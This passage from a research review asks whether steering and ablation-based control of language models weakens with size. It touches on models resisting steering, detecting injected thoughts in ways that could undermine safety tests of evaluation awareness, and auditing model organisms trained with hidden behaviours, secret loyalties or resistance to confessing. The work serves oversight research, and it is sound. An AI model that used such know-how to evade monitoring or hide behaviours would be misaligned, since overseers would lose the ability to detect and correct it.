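The share restored drops mainly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and there is only one training run at each size, so this could be a peculiarity of a few models. Results from a second model family, OPT, make that less likely. The researchers damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose with model size, from 41% in the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters) to 98% in the largest (6.7 billion), and from 55% to 91% in Pythia. All of these results come from a single task with a fixed sentence pattern.

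No study described here shows self-repair growing with model size. If Gupta and colleagues' trend holds above 12 billion parameters and on other tasks, ablating a component should work better in large models than small-model tests suggest. The highly concentrated circuits that Venkatesh reports in Qwen2.5 are also evidence against the idea that large models are generally redundant.

### Steering that fades in later layers

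Steering adds something to a model instead of removing a component, so it could fail in a different way if later layers undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), researchers steered a model towards happiness at one layer, then measured happiness at later layers using probes (simple classifiers trained on activations). The effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. When they steered at a range of layers, the effect lasted until the output.

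*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports something similar in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token after another. The researchers altered the models' internal signal of how far along this process was. When they did this at layer 6, the probes' readings in the final blocks were almost the same as without steering.

Later layers may have corrected these changes, but dilution could have a similar effect. The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a vector that displaces the stream by 20% at an early layer displaces it by only 4% once the norm is five times as large. Either way, steering at only one layer could make a deep model look less controllable than it would be with steering at several. Neither result shows whether the effect fades more in larger models, and the Llama 2 refusal data didn't fit the idea that additional layers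 dilute the vector's effect.

Some evidence suggests that a model's size affects how it responds to small changes in its activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output hardly changed within a region but changed quickly at its boundary, and this boundary was sharper in larger models. A weak intervention might therefore have little effect on a large model, while a slightly stronger one changes its output abruptly. This could contribute to the narrower steering window in larger Gemma 3 models, although moving between two natural activations isn't the same as adding a steering vector.

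### Recovery in the text

A model can also recover after steering has changed what it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked the models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while amplifying an SAE feature for an unrelated topic at every token. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

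Features differ in how strongly they affect a model, so the researchers calibrated the steering strength for each one, aiming for an average score of 30 on the first attempt. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then added "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

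McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered responses and did better than its first attempt in 3.8%. The other models started again in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. No model started again in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. The effect doesn't depend on SAE features, since Llama 3.3 70B also had a recovery rate of 3.6% when steered with vectors made from Wikipedia articles.

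Even in the most resistant model, more than 96% of steered responses showed no successful explicit recovery. Recovery this rare can't account for a large loss of control. The calibration also gave every model roughly the same first-attempt score, so the study doesn't test whether larger models need stronger steering to go off-topic in the first place.

#### What triggers a recovery

The model might start again because it detects a disturbance in its activations, or because the text so far doesn't answer the question. To separate these, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses and had an unsteered copy of the model continue them as if it had written them. The unsteered copy started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model started again in only 2% to 3% of responses to the same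 questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. This suggests that off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and that continued steering makes recovery harder.

Once the model has restarted, its own on-topic words could keep it on track. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recoveries. The model scored an average of 8.7 when steered with no preceding text and 30.4 when steered after an on-topic passage as long as the text that followed the correction. What it had actually written after correcting itself averaged 54.5. An on-topic passage therefore explains a little under half of the improvement. They suggest that the rest may come from the particular wording of the correction or from processes inside the model. A simpler possible explanation is that they selected the 447 cases because the model recovered, while the other two conditions included failures, which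 gives the real corrections an advantage.

Ablation gives better evidence for an internal contribution. The researchers found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero reduced repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features that were equally active didn't reduce either. A check on 20 new questions had similar results, but successful recoveries fell only from about 12 in 239 responses to 9 in 238, too few to add much evidence. Only about half of the 26 features were more active on off-topic text, so they don't form a simple detector of it.

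Prompting the models to stop and get back on track if they noticed themselves going off-topic had a much larger effect. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B made repeated attempts in 31.7% of responses, up from 7.4%, and successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The smaller models gained less. The instruction may have improved the larger model's monitoring of its answers, or just made it more likely to write phrases that announce a new start.

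Training can also produce self-correction phrases in a small model. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction. The model then restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

#### Size and the other differences

The study includes only one 70-billion-parameter model, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that model's other differences. Llama 3.3 70B was released later than Llama 3.1 8B, and the remaining models belong to another family, Gemma, and used different SAEs. The Gemma SAEs came from base models, although the researchers steered instruction-tuned ones.

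The researchers also steered the 70-billion-parameter model 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 59% to 62% in the three smallest models, which left it more layers to process the disturbance. They chose this layer over a later one for which they also had an SAE, partly because it produced clearer recoveries. Steering depth probably isn't the whole explanation, because they steered Gemma 2 27B at 48% and it still recovered in fewer than 1% of responses.

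The scoring counts only explicit restarts, so a model that returns to the question without saying so doesn't count as recovering. If smaller models do this more often, the difference between sizes could shrink or reverse. The researchers tried a second scoring method to catch silent recoveries, but abandoned it after checking 40 responses by hand. The responses it scored 8 or higher out of 10 averaged 3.3 when scored by a human.

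The topics were also unusually easy to recognize as mistakes. The researchers excluded the more abstract features because models have trouble recognizing that kind of steering as abnormal. Steering a model to be more honest wouldn't fill its answer with text about body positions, so the answer might contain nothing to prompt a restart.

### Whether models detect steering

A model might also detect steering directly, before it affects the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought, added a vector for a concept such as text in capitals, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it about 20% of the time, often before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept to them.

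The most capable models Lindsey tested generally did best, but the trend wasn't consistent across the other models. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained not to refuse requests did better. This makes it hard to separate capability from willingness to answer in this comparison.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, could detect injected thoughts. Under the standard prompt, both detected some injections, and neither reported one when nothing had been injected. The larger model detected more. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected, so the ability to tell the difference came from later training.

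Safety training appears to hide some of this ability. Removing the direction associated with refusal from the finished Gemma model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A change in training can therefore change the detection rate severalfold at the same model size.

Yes-or-no questions can give misleading results in small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to say yes to everything, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They therefore injected a vector into one of several sentences and asked the model which one it was. Guessing would score 20%. At their best settings, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored at most 20%, about 65% and about 88%. On a related test, identifying which of two sentences had the stronger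 injection, Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored roughly 85%, 90% and 95%.

Detection generally improved with size in these models, but training could make a smaller model better at it than a larger one. Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on examples of their own altered activations. When the models had ten sentences to choose from, average accuracy over all layers and strengths rose from 9.6% to 60.6% in the 1-billion-parameter model, but only from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Steering Awareness* (2025) also reports reliable detection in trained models much smaller than Claude.

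The trend also does not clearly continue among the largest open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen3 235B detected injections at lower strengths than the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The models could notice that something was unusual without reliably identifying the injected concept.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell steered trials from unsteered ones better than chance. A harder test also asks models to distinguish a change in their activations from a change in the input text, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes evidence that models which pass the simpler test can't do this reliably. They may therefore be responding to anything out of place rather than to steering specifically.

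Detection rates don't measure whether noticing a steering vector makes it less effective, so even accurate detection doesn't show that a model can resist steering, and can't by itself explain a loss of control. Detection could still interfere with safety tests in which laboratories use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, because a model that notices the steering has a new clue that someone is testing it. Asking the model may not reveal whether it has noticed, since in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B the signal in favour of answering "yes" rose in the middle layers and then weakened before the output.

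## Superposition and components shared between tasks

An intervention can also change things it wasn't aimed at. If features overlap, pushing a model along one also pushes it along others. If tasks share components, switching off a component for one task also removes it from the other tasks that use it. As models grow, the geometry of overlap should make steering cleaner unless something offsets it, while shared components alone give no reason to expect a trend in either direction.

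### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in a network small enough to draw. The network compresses the strengths of five features into two numbers, then tries to recover all five:

h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Here x contains the five strengths, and each column of W is the direction for one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a negative bias b also removes small positive numbers.

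If the features are usually present, the trained network represents only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. As the features become rarer, it represents more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then as all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81.

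Suppose the five features, in order around the pentagon, are praise, French, cooking, law and football. A text that contains only praise, at strength 1, gives readings of 1 for praise, 0.31 for French and football, and −0.81 for cooking and law. Adding a bias of −0.31 leaves only praise above zero. But a text that contains both praise and cooking gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for French, so the same bias leaves only French. Such errors add little to the training loss, because rare features seldom occur together.

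Steering makes praise and cooking occur together. If a researcher adds the praise direction at every token of a recipe, this network will register French instead of praise or cooking.

### Overlap and width

Language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for nearly orthogonal features. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small (width 768) and 0.011 in Llama 2 70B (width 8,192). A push of a given size along one feature therefore disturbs an unrelated feature less than a third as much in the wider model.

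Small cosines still matter because steering often takes a large push. The smaller of the two figures from Shih and colleagues is a push 26 times as long as the median natural change. A push of that length would move an unrelated feature by about 0.94 times the median natural change in a model of width 768, and by about 0.29 times in a model of width 8,192.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained similar toy networks at a range of widths. When the networks represented every feature, the more common features spread out so that their typical overlap was about 1/√d, where d is the width. Only about d²/2 directions can overlap this little, which is roughly 295,000 at a width of 768 and 34 million at 8,192. The rarer features had larger overlaps, so steering towards a rare concept may have more side effects than steering towards a common one.

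They then examined four families of real models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the directions for output tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as predicted. But tokens are an easy case, because a model family usually has the same vocabulary at every size, while the number of concepts a model represents may well grow with size.

The benefit of width is also modest. Liu and colleagues estimate that a Chinchilla model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.5 times as wide, which would reduce the typical overlap by 37%. They also note that developers seem to have added mainly depth between 70 and 700 billion parameters. Frontier models may therefore get little of this benefit.

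### What could cancel the benefit of width

A larger model might represent more features. A push would then disturb each feature less but disturb more of them. With n features in random directions, the combined disturbance (the square root of the summed squares) is roughly:

combined disturbance = push × √(n/d)

The table gives invented feature counts for a push of size 1.

| Width | Features | Typical change in each feature | Combined disturbance |
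|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.036 | 3.6 |
| 8,192 | 10,000 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 8,192 | 107,000 | 0.011 | 3.6 |
| 8,192 | 1,140,000 | 0.011 | 11.8 |

In the third row, the number of features grows in proportion to width, and the combined disturbance is the same as in the small model. In the last row, the number of features grows with the square of width, and the combined disturbance is about three times as large. Even a million tiny disturbances do no harm if later layers filter out small readings, as the bias does in the toy network. But if the disturbances add up in the output, the larger model will be harder to steer cleanly.

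The best evidence on feature counts comes from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design, allowing 32 features to be active at a time. The larger the model, the more features the SAE needed to reach the same reconstruction error. This fits the idea that larger models represent more features, but it doesn't settle whether the number of features grows faster than the model's width. Larger models are normally wider, and a wider vector may take more features to reconstruct even if the number of features only keeps pace with width.

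#### Related features

The width argument also assumes that features point in random directions, but related features probably don't. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and giving examples, and tested Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, they steered the behaviours that responded reliably (47 to 52, depending on the model). Another model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

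Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, by a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control test, random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A random direction overlaps with every feature by about 1/√d, so if chance overlap caused most side effects, random directions should have caused them too. Most of the side effects must therefore come from relationships that the models learned, and extra width won't necessarily remove those.

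A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects in all three models. Whatever the intended target, steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or terser.

Even learned overlap between steering vectors only partly explains side effects. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't account for side effects that differ depending on which of two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating, from unsteered text, how later layers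 transform a change in activations. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be strongest, their method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

#### Feature splitting

Larger SAEs also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for refusal, and a larger one has separate features for refusing medical, legal, violent and sexual requests. If each covers a quarter of the cases, amplifying one will affect only a quarter of the refusals that the single feature did. Splitting should therefore weaken the effect on the target behavior, though it probably also reduces side effects.

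A broad feature can split into several narrow ones when researchers train a larger SAE on the same language model. Since larger models seem to need larger SAEs, a team might amplify one broad feature in a small model and one narrow feature in a large one, then wrongly conclude that the large model is harder to steer. Amplifying all the corresponding narrow features together would make the comparison fairer. A steering vector averaged over varied examples avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an SAE.

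An SAE can also miss part of what a model represents, and researchers can't use it to steer with the parts it misses. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million features. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the compute.

### Components that serve several tasks

Some attention heads perform simple operations that many tasks require, such as copying an earlier token or matching a repeated token to its first occurrence. Merullo and colleagues found heads of both kinds in the circuits for naming the indirect object and for naming an object's colour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites similar findings for tasks that involve continuing a sequence, such as counting upwards.

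Suppose a copying head serves ten tasks. One is repeating customers' names from private documents, which a team wants to stop the model from doing. The model succeeds at each task 90% of the time with the head on and 60% with it off. The team tests only the task it wants to stop and finds a 30-point drop. Switching off a random head lowers success by 1 point, so the team concludes that it has found the right head. But success on the other nine tasks, which might include quoting a source and reusing a variable name in code, has also dropped by 30 points each.

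A broad test could miss this too. If the team checks 99 other tasks and only nine use the head, the average loss is 270/99, or about 2.7 points. That is within a 3-point limit on side effects, so the team should also look at the tasks that lost the most.

Even a test of the right ability can miss damage if its prompts are too narrow. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* built steering vectors from differences in average activations and tested them on Gemma-2 2B. On English prompts, the concept score rose by 0.31 points out of 2, while the score for relevance to the user's request fell by 0.27. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept score rose by the same amount, but relevance fell by 0.61. Of the 13 methods compared this way, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English.

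Even if tasks share components, control doesn't necessarily get worse with size. A larger model can do more tasks, so each head might serve more of them, but it also has more heads to divide the tasks among. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. The most important heads for Merullo and colleagues' two tasks overlapped less in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 Large, while Venkatesh disrupted two quite different tasks by ablating a single head in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

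### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of one task and specific to that task. They used six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions, and five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every attention head and MLP block, and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

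Consistency is the average share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the circuits one at a time:

specificity gap = drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit − average drop in its accuracy after ablating the other tasks' circuits

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, so the addition circuit is barely specific to addition. The procedure was also repeated with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

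| Unit | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Both results are bad for control. Ablating a circuit of heads and blocks harms unrelated tasks about as much as the intended one. A circuit of neurons is far more specific, but it includes only a small fraction of the neurons that matter for any one example. In Gemma-2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested SAE features, the features had much the same problem as neurons. Feature splitting doesn't seem to be the reason, because SAEs with four times as many features gave about the same consistency on three tasks.

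The 10% threshold partly explains the result for heads and MLP blocks. Gemma-2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and the top 10% for an addition problem contains, on average, 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. Ablating nearly every MLP block would badly impair a model on almost any task. In all five models, the circuits for different tasks share most of their MLP blocks, so the circuits can hardly be specific to one task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP blocks.

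This threshold could make larger models look even less specific. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, the top 10% would contain 520 components, enough to include all 80 MLP blocks. Researchers comparing model sizes should therefore choose circuits by how much performance they account for, or treat heads and MLP blocks separately.

The results also depend on the method for estimating importance. With a second method, the average gap for heads and blocks was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between the first method's circuits for different tasks. A team that used one method on a small model and the other on a large one could mistake this disagreement for an effect of model size.

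The range from 2.6 to 4 billion parameters is too narrow to show a trend. The largest model, Qwen3 4B, had the most specific neuron circuits, with a gap of 43.5 points compared with 20 to 31 in the others. But it was also the only Qwen model and had the highest accuracy on several tasks, so its accuracy could fall further. Li and Subramani suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity for each task to have a circuit that is both consistent and specific. If so, their small-model results would understate how well circuits can be used to control larger models.

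### Side effects at two sizes

Three studies measured the side effects of steering at two sizes in one model family. The table shows gains and losses relative to the unsteered model.

| Models | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Gain in target concept (scale 0 to 2) | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| | Average loss on eleven other measures | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama, 8B and 70B | Gain in target behaviour (scale 0 to 5) | 0.56 | 0.48 |
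| | Loss of exam accuracy | 17.8 points | 12.1 points |
| | Loss of coherence (scale 1 to 5) | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3, 4B and 12B | Share of tested pairs with a side effect | 33% | 49% |

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports the Gemma-2 figures, which were obtained with A-PSR, a method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token. The eleven other measures, each rescaled to a common range, cover fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and similar qualities. The loss on these measures per point of target effect was about 0.09 in both models. A-PSR acts at every layer, so a poor choice of layer can't have distorted the comparison.

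*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that finds suitable SAE features from a written description and amplifies them. The tool steered Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic, while they answered 171 questions from the MMLU exam. For each 0.1-point gain in the target style, accuracy fell by 3.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points in the 70-billion one. Coherence fell by 0.42 and 0.22 points respectively, a proportionally larger difference between the models.

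These results favour the larger model, but the two models come from different Llama releases (3.1 and 3.3) and have different SAEs. The loss of accuracy also depended on the style, which the average doesn't show. Steering towards an educational style reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing, and the larger model's to 62%. Steering towards a motivational style reduced even the larger model's accuracy to 36%. When Sprejer and colleagues asked for the style in the prompt instead, neither model lost accuracy, but the style score rose by only 0.20 points in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one.

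Hao and colleagues found the opposite with another steering method. At the same raw strength, it lowered the MMLU score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but raised that of the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model also did worse in the OLMo-2 comparison, where Deshpande and colleagues report that steering rapidly reduced the variety of its answers.

The larger Gemma-3 model had more side effects than the smaller one, but stronger steering could have produced the difference even if the two models' features were equally entangled. Ong and colleagues steered each model as strongly as they could without making the text degenerate. The strongest settings were 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.1 in the 12-billion-parameter model, in units scaled to the layer's activations. Qwen2.5 7B had side effects in 50% of pairs, slightly more than the larger Gemma model, so size doesn't explain the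 differences between the three models. Dividing each side effect by the change in the target behaviour would have made the comparison fairer.

The choice of layer can matter more than any of these differences in size. Billa divided the gain in a target word's probability by the disturbance to the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma-2 2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer chosen using the logit lens and 0.094 at the middle layer.

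## Toy tasks and purpose-built test models

An unusually easy test case can inflate a result at any model size. Researchers may have chosen a narrow task, picked a behaviour because it responded well to their method, or trained a model to have the property the method then found.

### Favourable cases

Suppose a team tries to steer 20 behaviours in a small model, succeeds with 8 and publishes only those, so the method seems to work every time. A second team needs to control one particular behaviour in a large model and can't swap it for an easier one. If the method works on 40% of behaviours in models of every size, the second team will probably fail, and may well blame the size of its model. Braun and colleagues found that the effectiveness of steering does vary widely between behaviours within a single Llama 2 model.

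Researchers can have good reasons to choose a favourable case. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) needed models with known peculiarities for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They chose the clearest cases of misbehaviour from a collection of models trained on bad advice. They also used a model trained to love cats, because no other open model of that kind had a reliable preference. These choices suited their study, but the results may not hold for weaker behaviours.

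Publishing successful experiments but not failed ones can have the same effect on a whole field. Nobody appears to have measured this in control or interpretability research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audited ten interpretability papers, but it checked whether they stated the assumptions behind their claims, not whether failed experiments went unpublished.

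Publication bias would also be hard to measure. The usual tests look for small, noisy studies with suspiciously large effects, and they need effects in comparable units, which studies of steering, editing and unlearning rarely provide. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of another area of machine learning, compared how often preprints reported improvements with how often papers from named journals or conferences did. Researchers could make the same comparison for control, but it would miss every experiment that nobody wrote up. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that publication bias can badly distort the evidence without leaving any sign in the published results.

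A better measurement would therefore need evidence from outside the published record. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), psychologists repeated 100 published studies and only about 36% replicated. In the nearest equivalent for control, Da Silva and colleagues tested earlier steering methods and found that the methods often failed. But they used many new models, so their result can't separate the effect of selective publication from real differences between models.

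### Traces of narrow training

A method is hard to test on a natural behaviour if nobody knows what the method should find. Researchers therefore often use model organisms, which are models they train to have a known property. They usually do this by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a single topic. For example, they might train a model on 40,000 documents that repeat the same false facts about baking cakes.

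Minder and colleagues tested whether this makes a planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the residual stream in the middle layer at the first five tokens. For each position, they calculated:

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, so δ should reveal little about it unless training had changed how the model processes text in general.

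They converted δ into tokens and also used it as a steering vector, at the highest strength that kept the output coherent. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When they steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

The study covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 investigated each one and guessed the topic of its training. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the organisms when it had the information from δ and could ask the model five questions. Without δ, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The scores varied little across the seven base models, so the traces seem to come from the narrow training and not from small size.

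Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training document is about the same topic, so a model can predict the documents better by keeping that topic active all the time. To test this, they replaced only the part of the activation along δ with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing other directions also did some harm.

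Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated text for every ten documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts GPT-5's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. However, some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, then learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no traces. A method that does well on narrowly trained models may therefore find much less in a commercial chatbot.

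### The same behaviour from different training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to teach models the same behaviour in different ways. Each model had about 1 billion parameters and learned one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

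Some models learned their quirks from example conversations and others from documents describing the quirk. Others learned through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the most realistic method, the researchers repeated a stage of the model's original DPO training with some of the data altered to include the quirk. They also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a quirk.

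They looked for the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The table shows how often the oracle led to the right quirk.

| How the model learned the quirk | Average success |
|---|---|
| All seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original DPO training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
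| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The training method changed the success rate severalfold between models of nearly the same size. If one team tested a small model trained on documents and another tested a large model trained with DPO, their results could show a steep decline in success rate that had nothing to do with size. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed little, so chance differences in training probably don't explain the variation.

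Szablewski and colleagues suggest that student models may be harder to read because they are trained on their teacher's ordinary answers, not on the oddly uniform text the teacher was trained on. They also found that mixing in unrelated data doesn't reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two, and had little effect in the other four.

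Training methods also matter in a large model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, using four training methods for each behaviour. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour by chatting with the model, with or without an extra tool. In models trained on documents and given milder training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

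One of those tools, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered the investigator's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because steering often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built with a single training method can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder cases. The researchers didn't match how strongly the different versions showed their behaviours, which could account for some of the variation.

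### From finding a behaviour to controlling it

These studies mostly measure how easily someone can find a planted behaviour, and none tests how completely an intervention removes one. If narrow training concentrates a behaviour in one direction, subtracting that direction should suppress it unusually well, but this is an inference from the traces.

There is some evidence that planted properties are easier to undo. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) suspect that what a model learns from narrow training is more fragile than what it learns from ordinary training. A commenter on their post had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a toy comparison, the lock was more fragile when it came from fine-tuning than when the model had learned it from the start. The commenter guessed that the original study of password-locked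 models had therefore underestimated, by a factor of 2 to 10, how many training examples it takes to recover a hidden ability.

Cloud and Slocum also point out that narrow training is sometimes realistic. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, and the later stages of a frontier model's training are probably much narrower than the first. A future model that schemes against its developers might also represent scheming internally during unrelated conversations, as the cake models represent cakes. If so, narrowly trained models would be a better test than they seem, but ordinary chat training leaves only faint traces, which suggests that many real behaviours will be less conspicuous.

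### More realistic test models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a model organism should not only show the planted behaviour but also keep the original model's general abilities and have natural-looking reasoning and activations. They checked 80 published models with 2 billion parameters that followed a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. Chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score, and a measure of how natural the reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%. Retraining with DPO recovered much of the loss.

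They also recommend merging the trained weights with the original ones:

merged weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · trained weights

When the trained model is merged with the original, q = 1 keeps all of the new training and q = 0 restores the original model. In a medical model trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, and it became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Merging also moved the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the original's.

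A more natural model is sometimes an easier test. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In the medical models, readings of the activations revealed more about a racial bias when medical accuracy was better, but less about a gender bias when chat quality was better. Damage to a model organism can therefore make a method look worse as well as better, though these are only correlations.

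The studies also disagree about mixing in other data. Minder and colleagues recommend it, while Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so. Adding it made the model's reasoning look less like the original's in all six of their comparisons, partly because the model copied the style of the added conversations. Their medical models had almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was nothing for it to fix. A model trained only on documents about cakes might still benefit from mixing.

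Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal report from June 2026, found that some planted behaviours are easy to spot. The AuditBench training documents describe a fictional system called PRISM-4. The 14-billion-parameter versions of the models trained on these documents mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 outputs. The flattery model credited PRISM-4 when asked what had inspired a book's author. An AuditBench developer replied that their main results came from the 70-billion-parameter versions. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of general damage to the models was weak, but agreed that the quirks were more conspicuous than they should be in a test of auditing methods.

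### When to expect the same mechanism in another model

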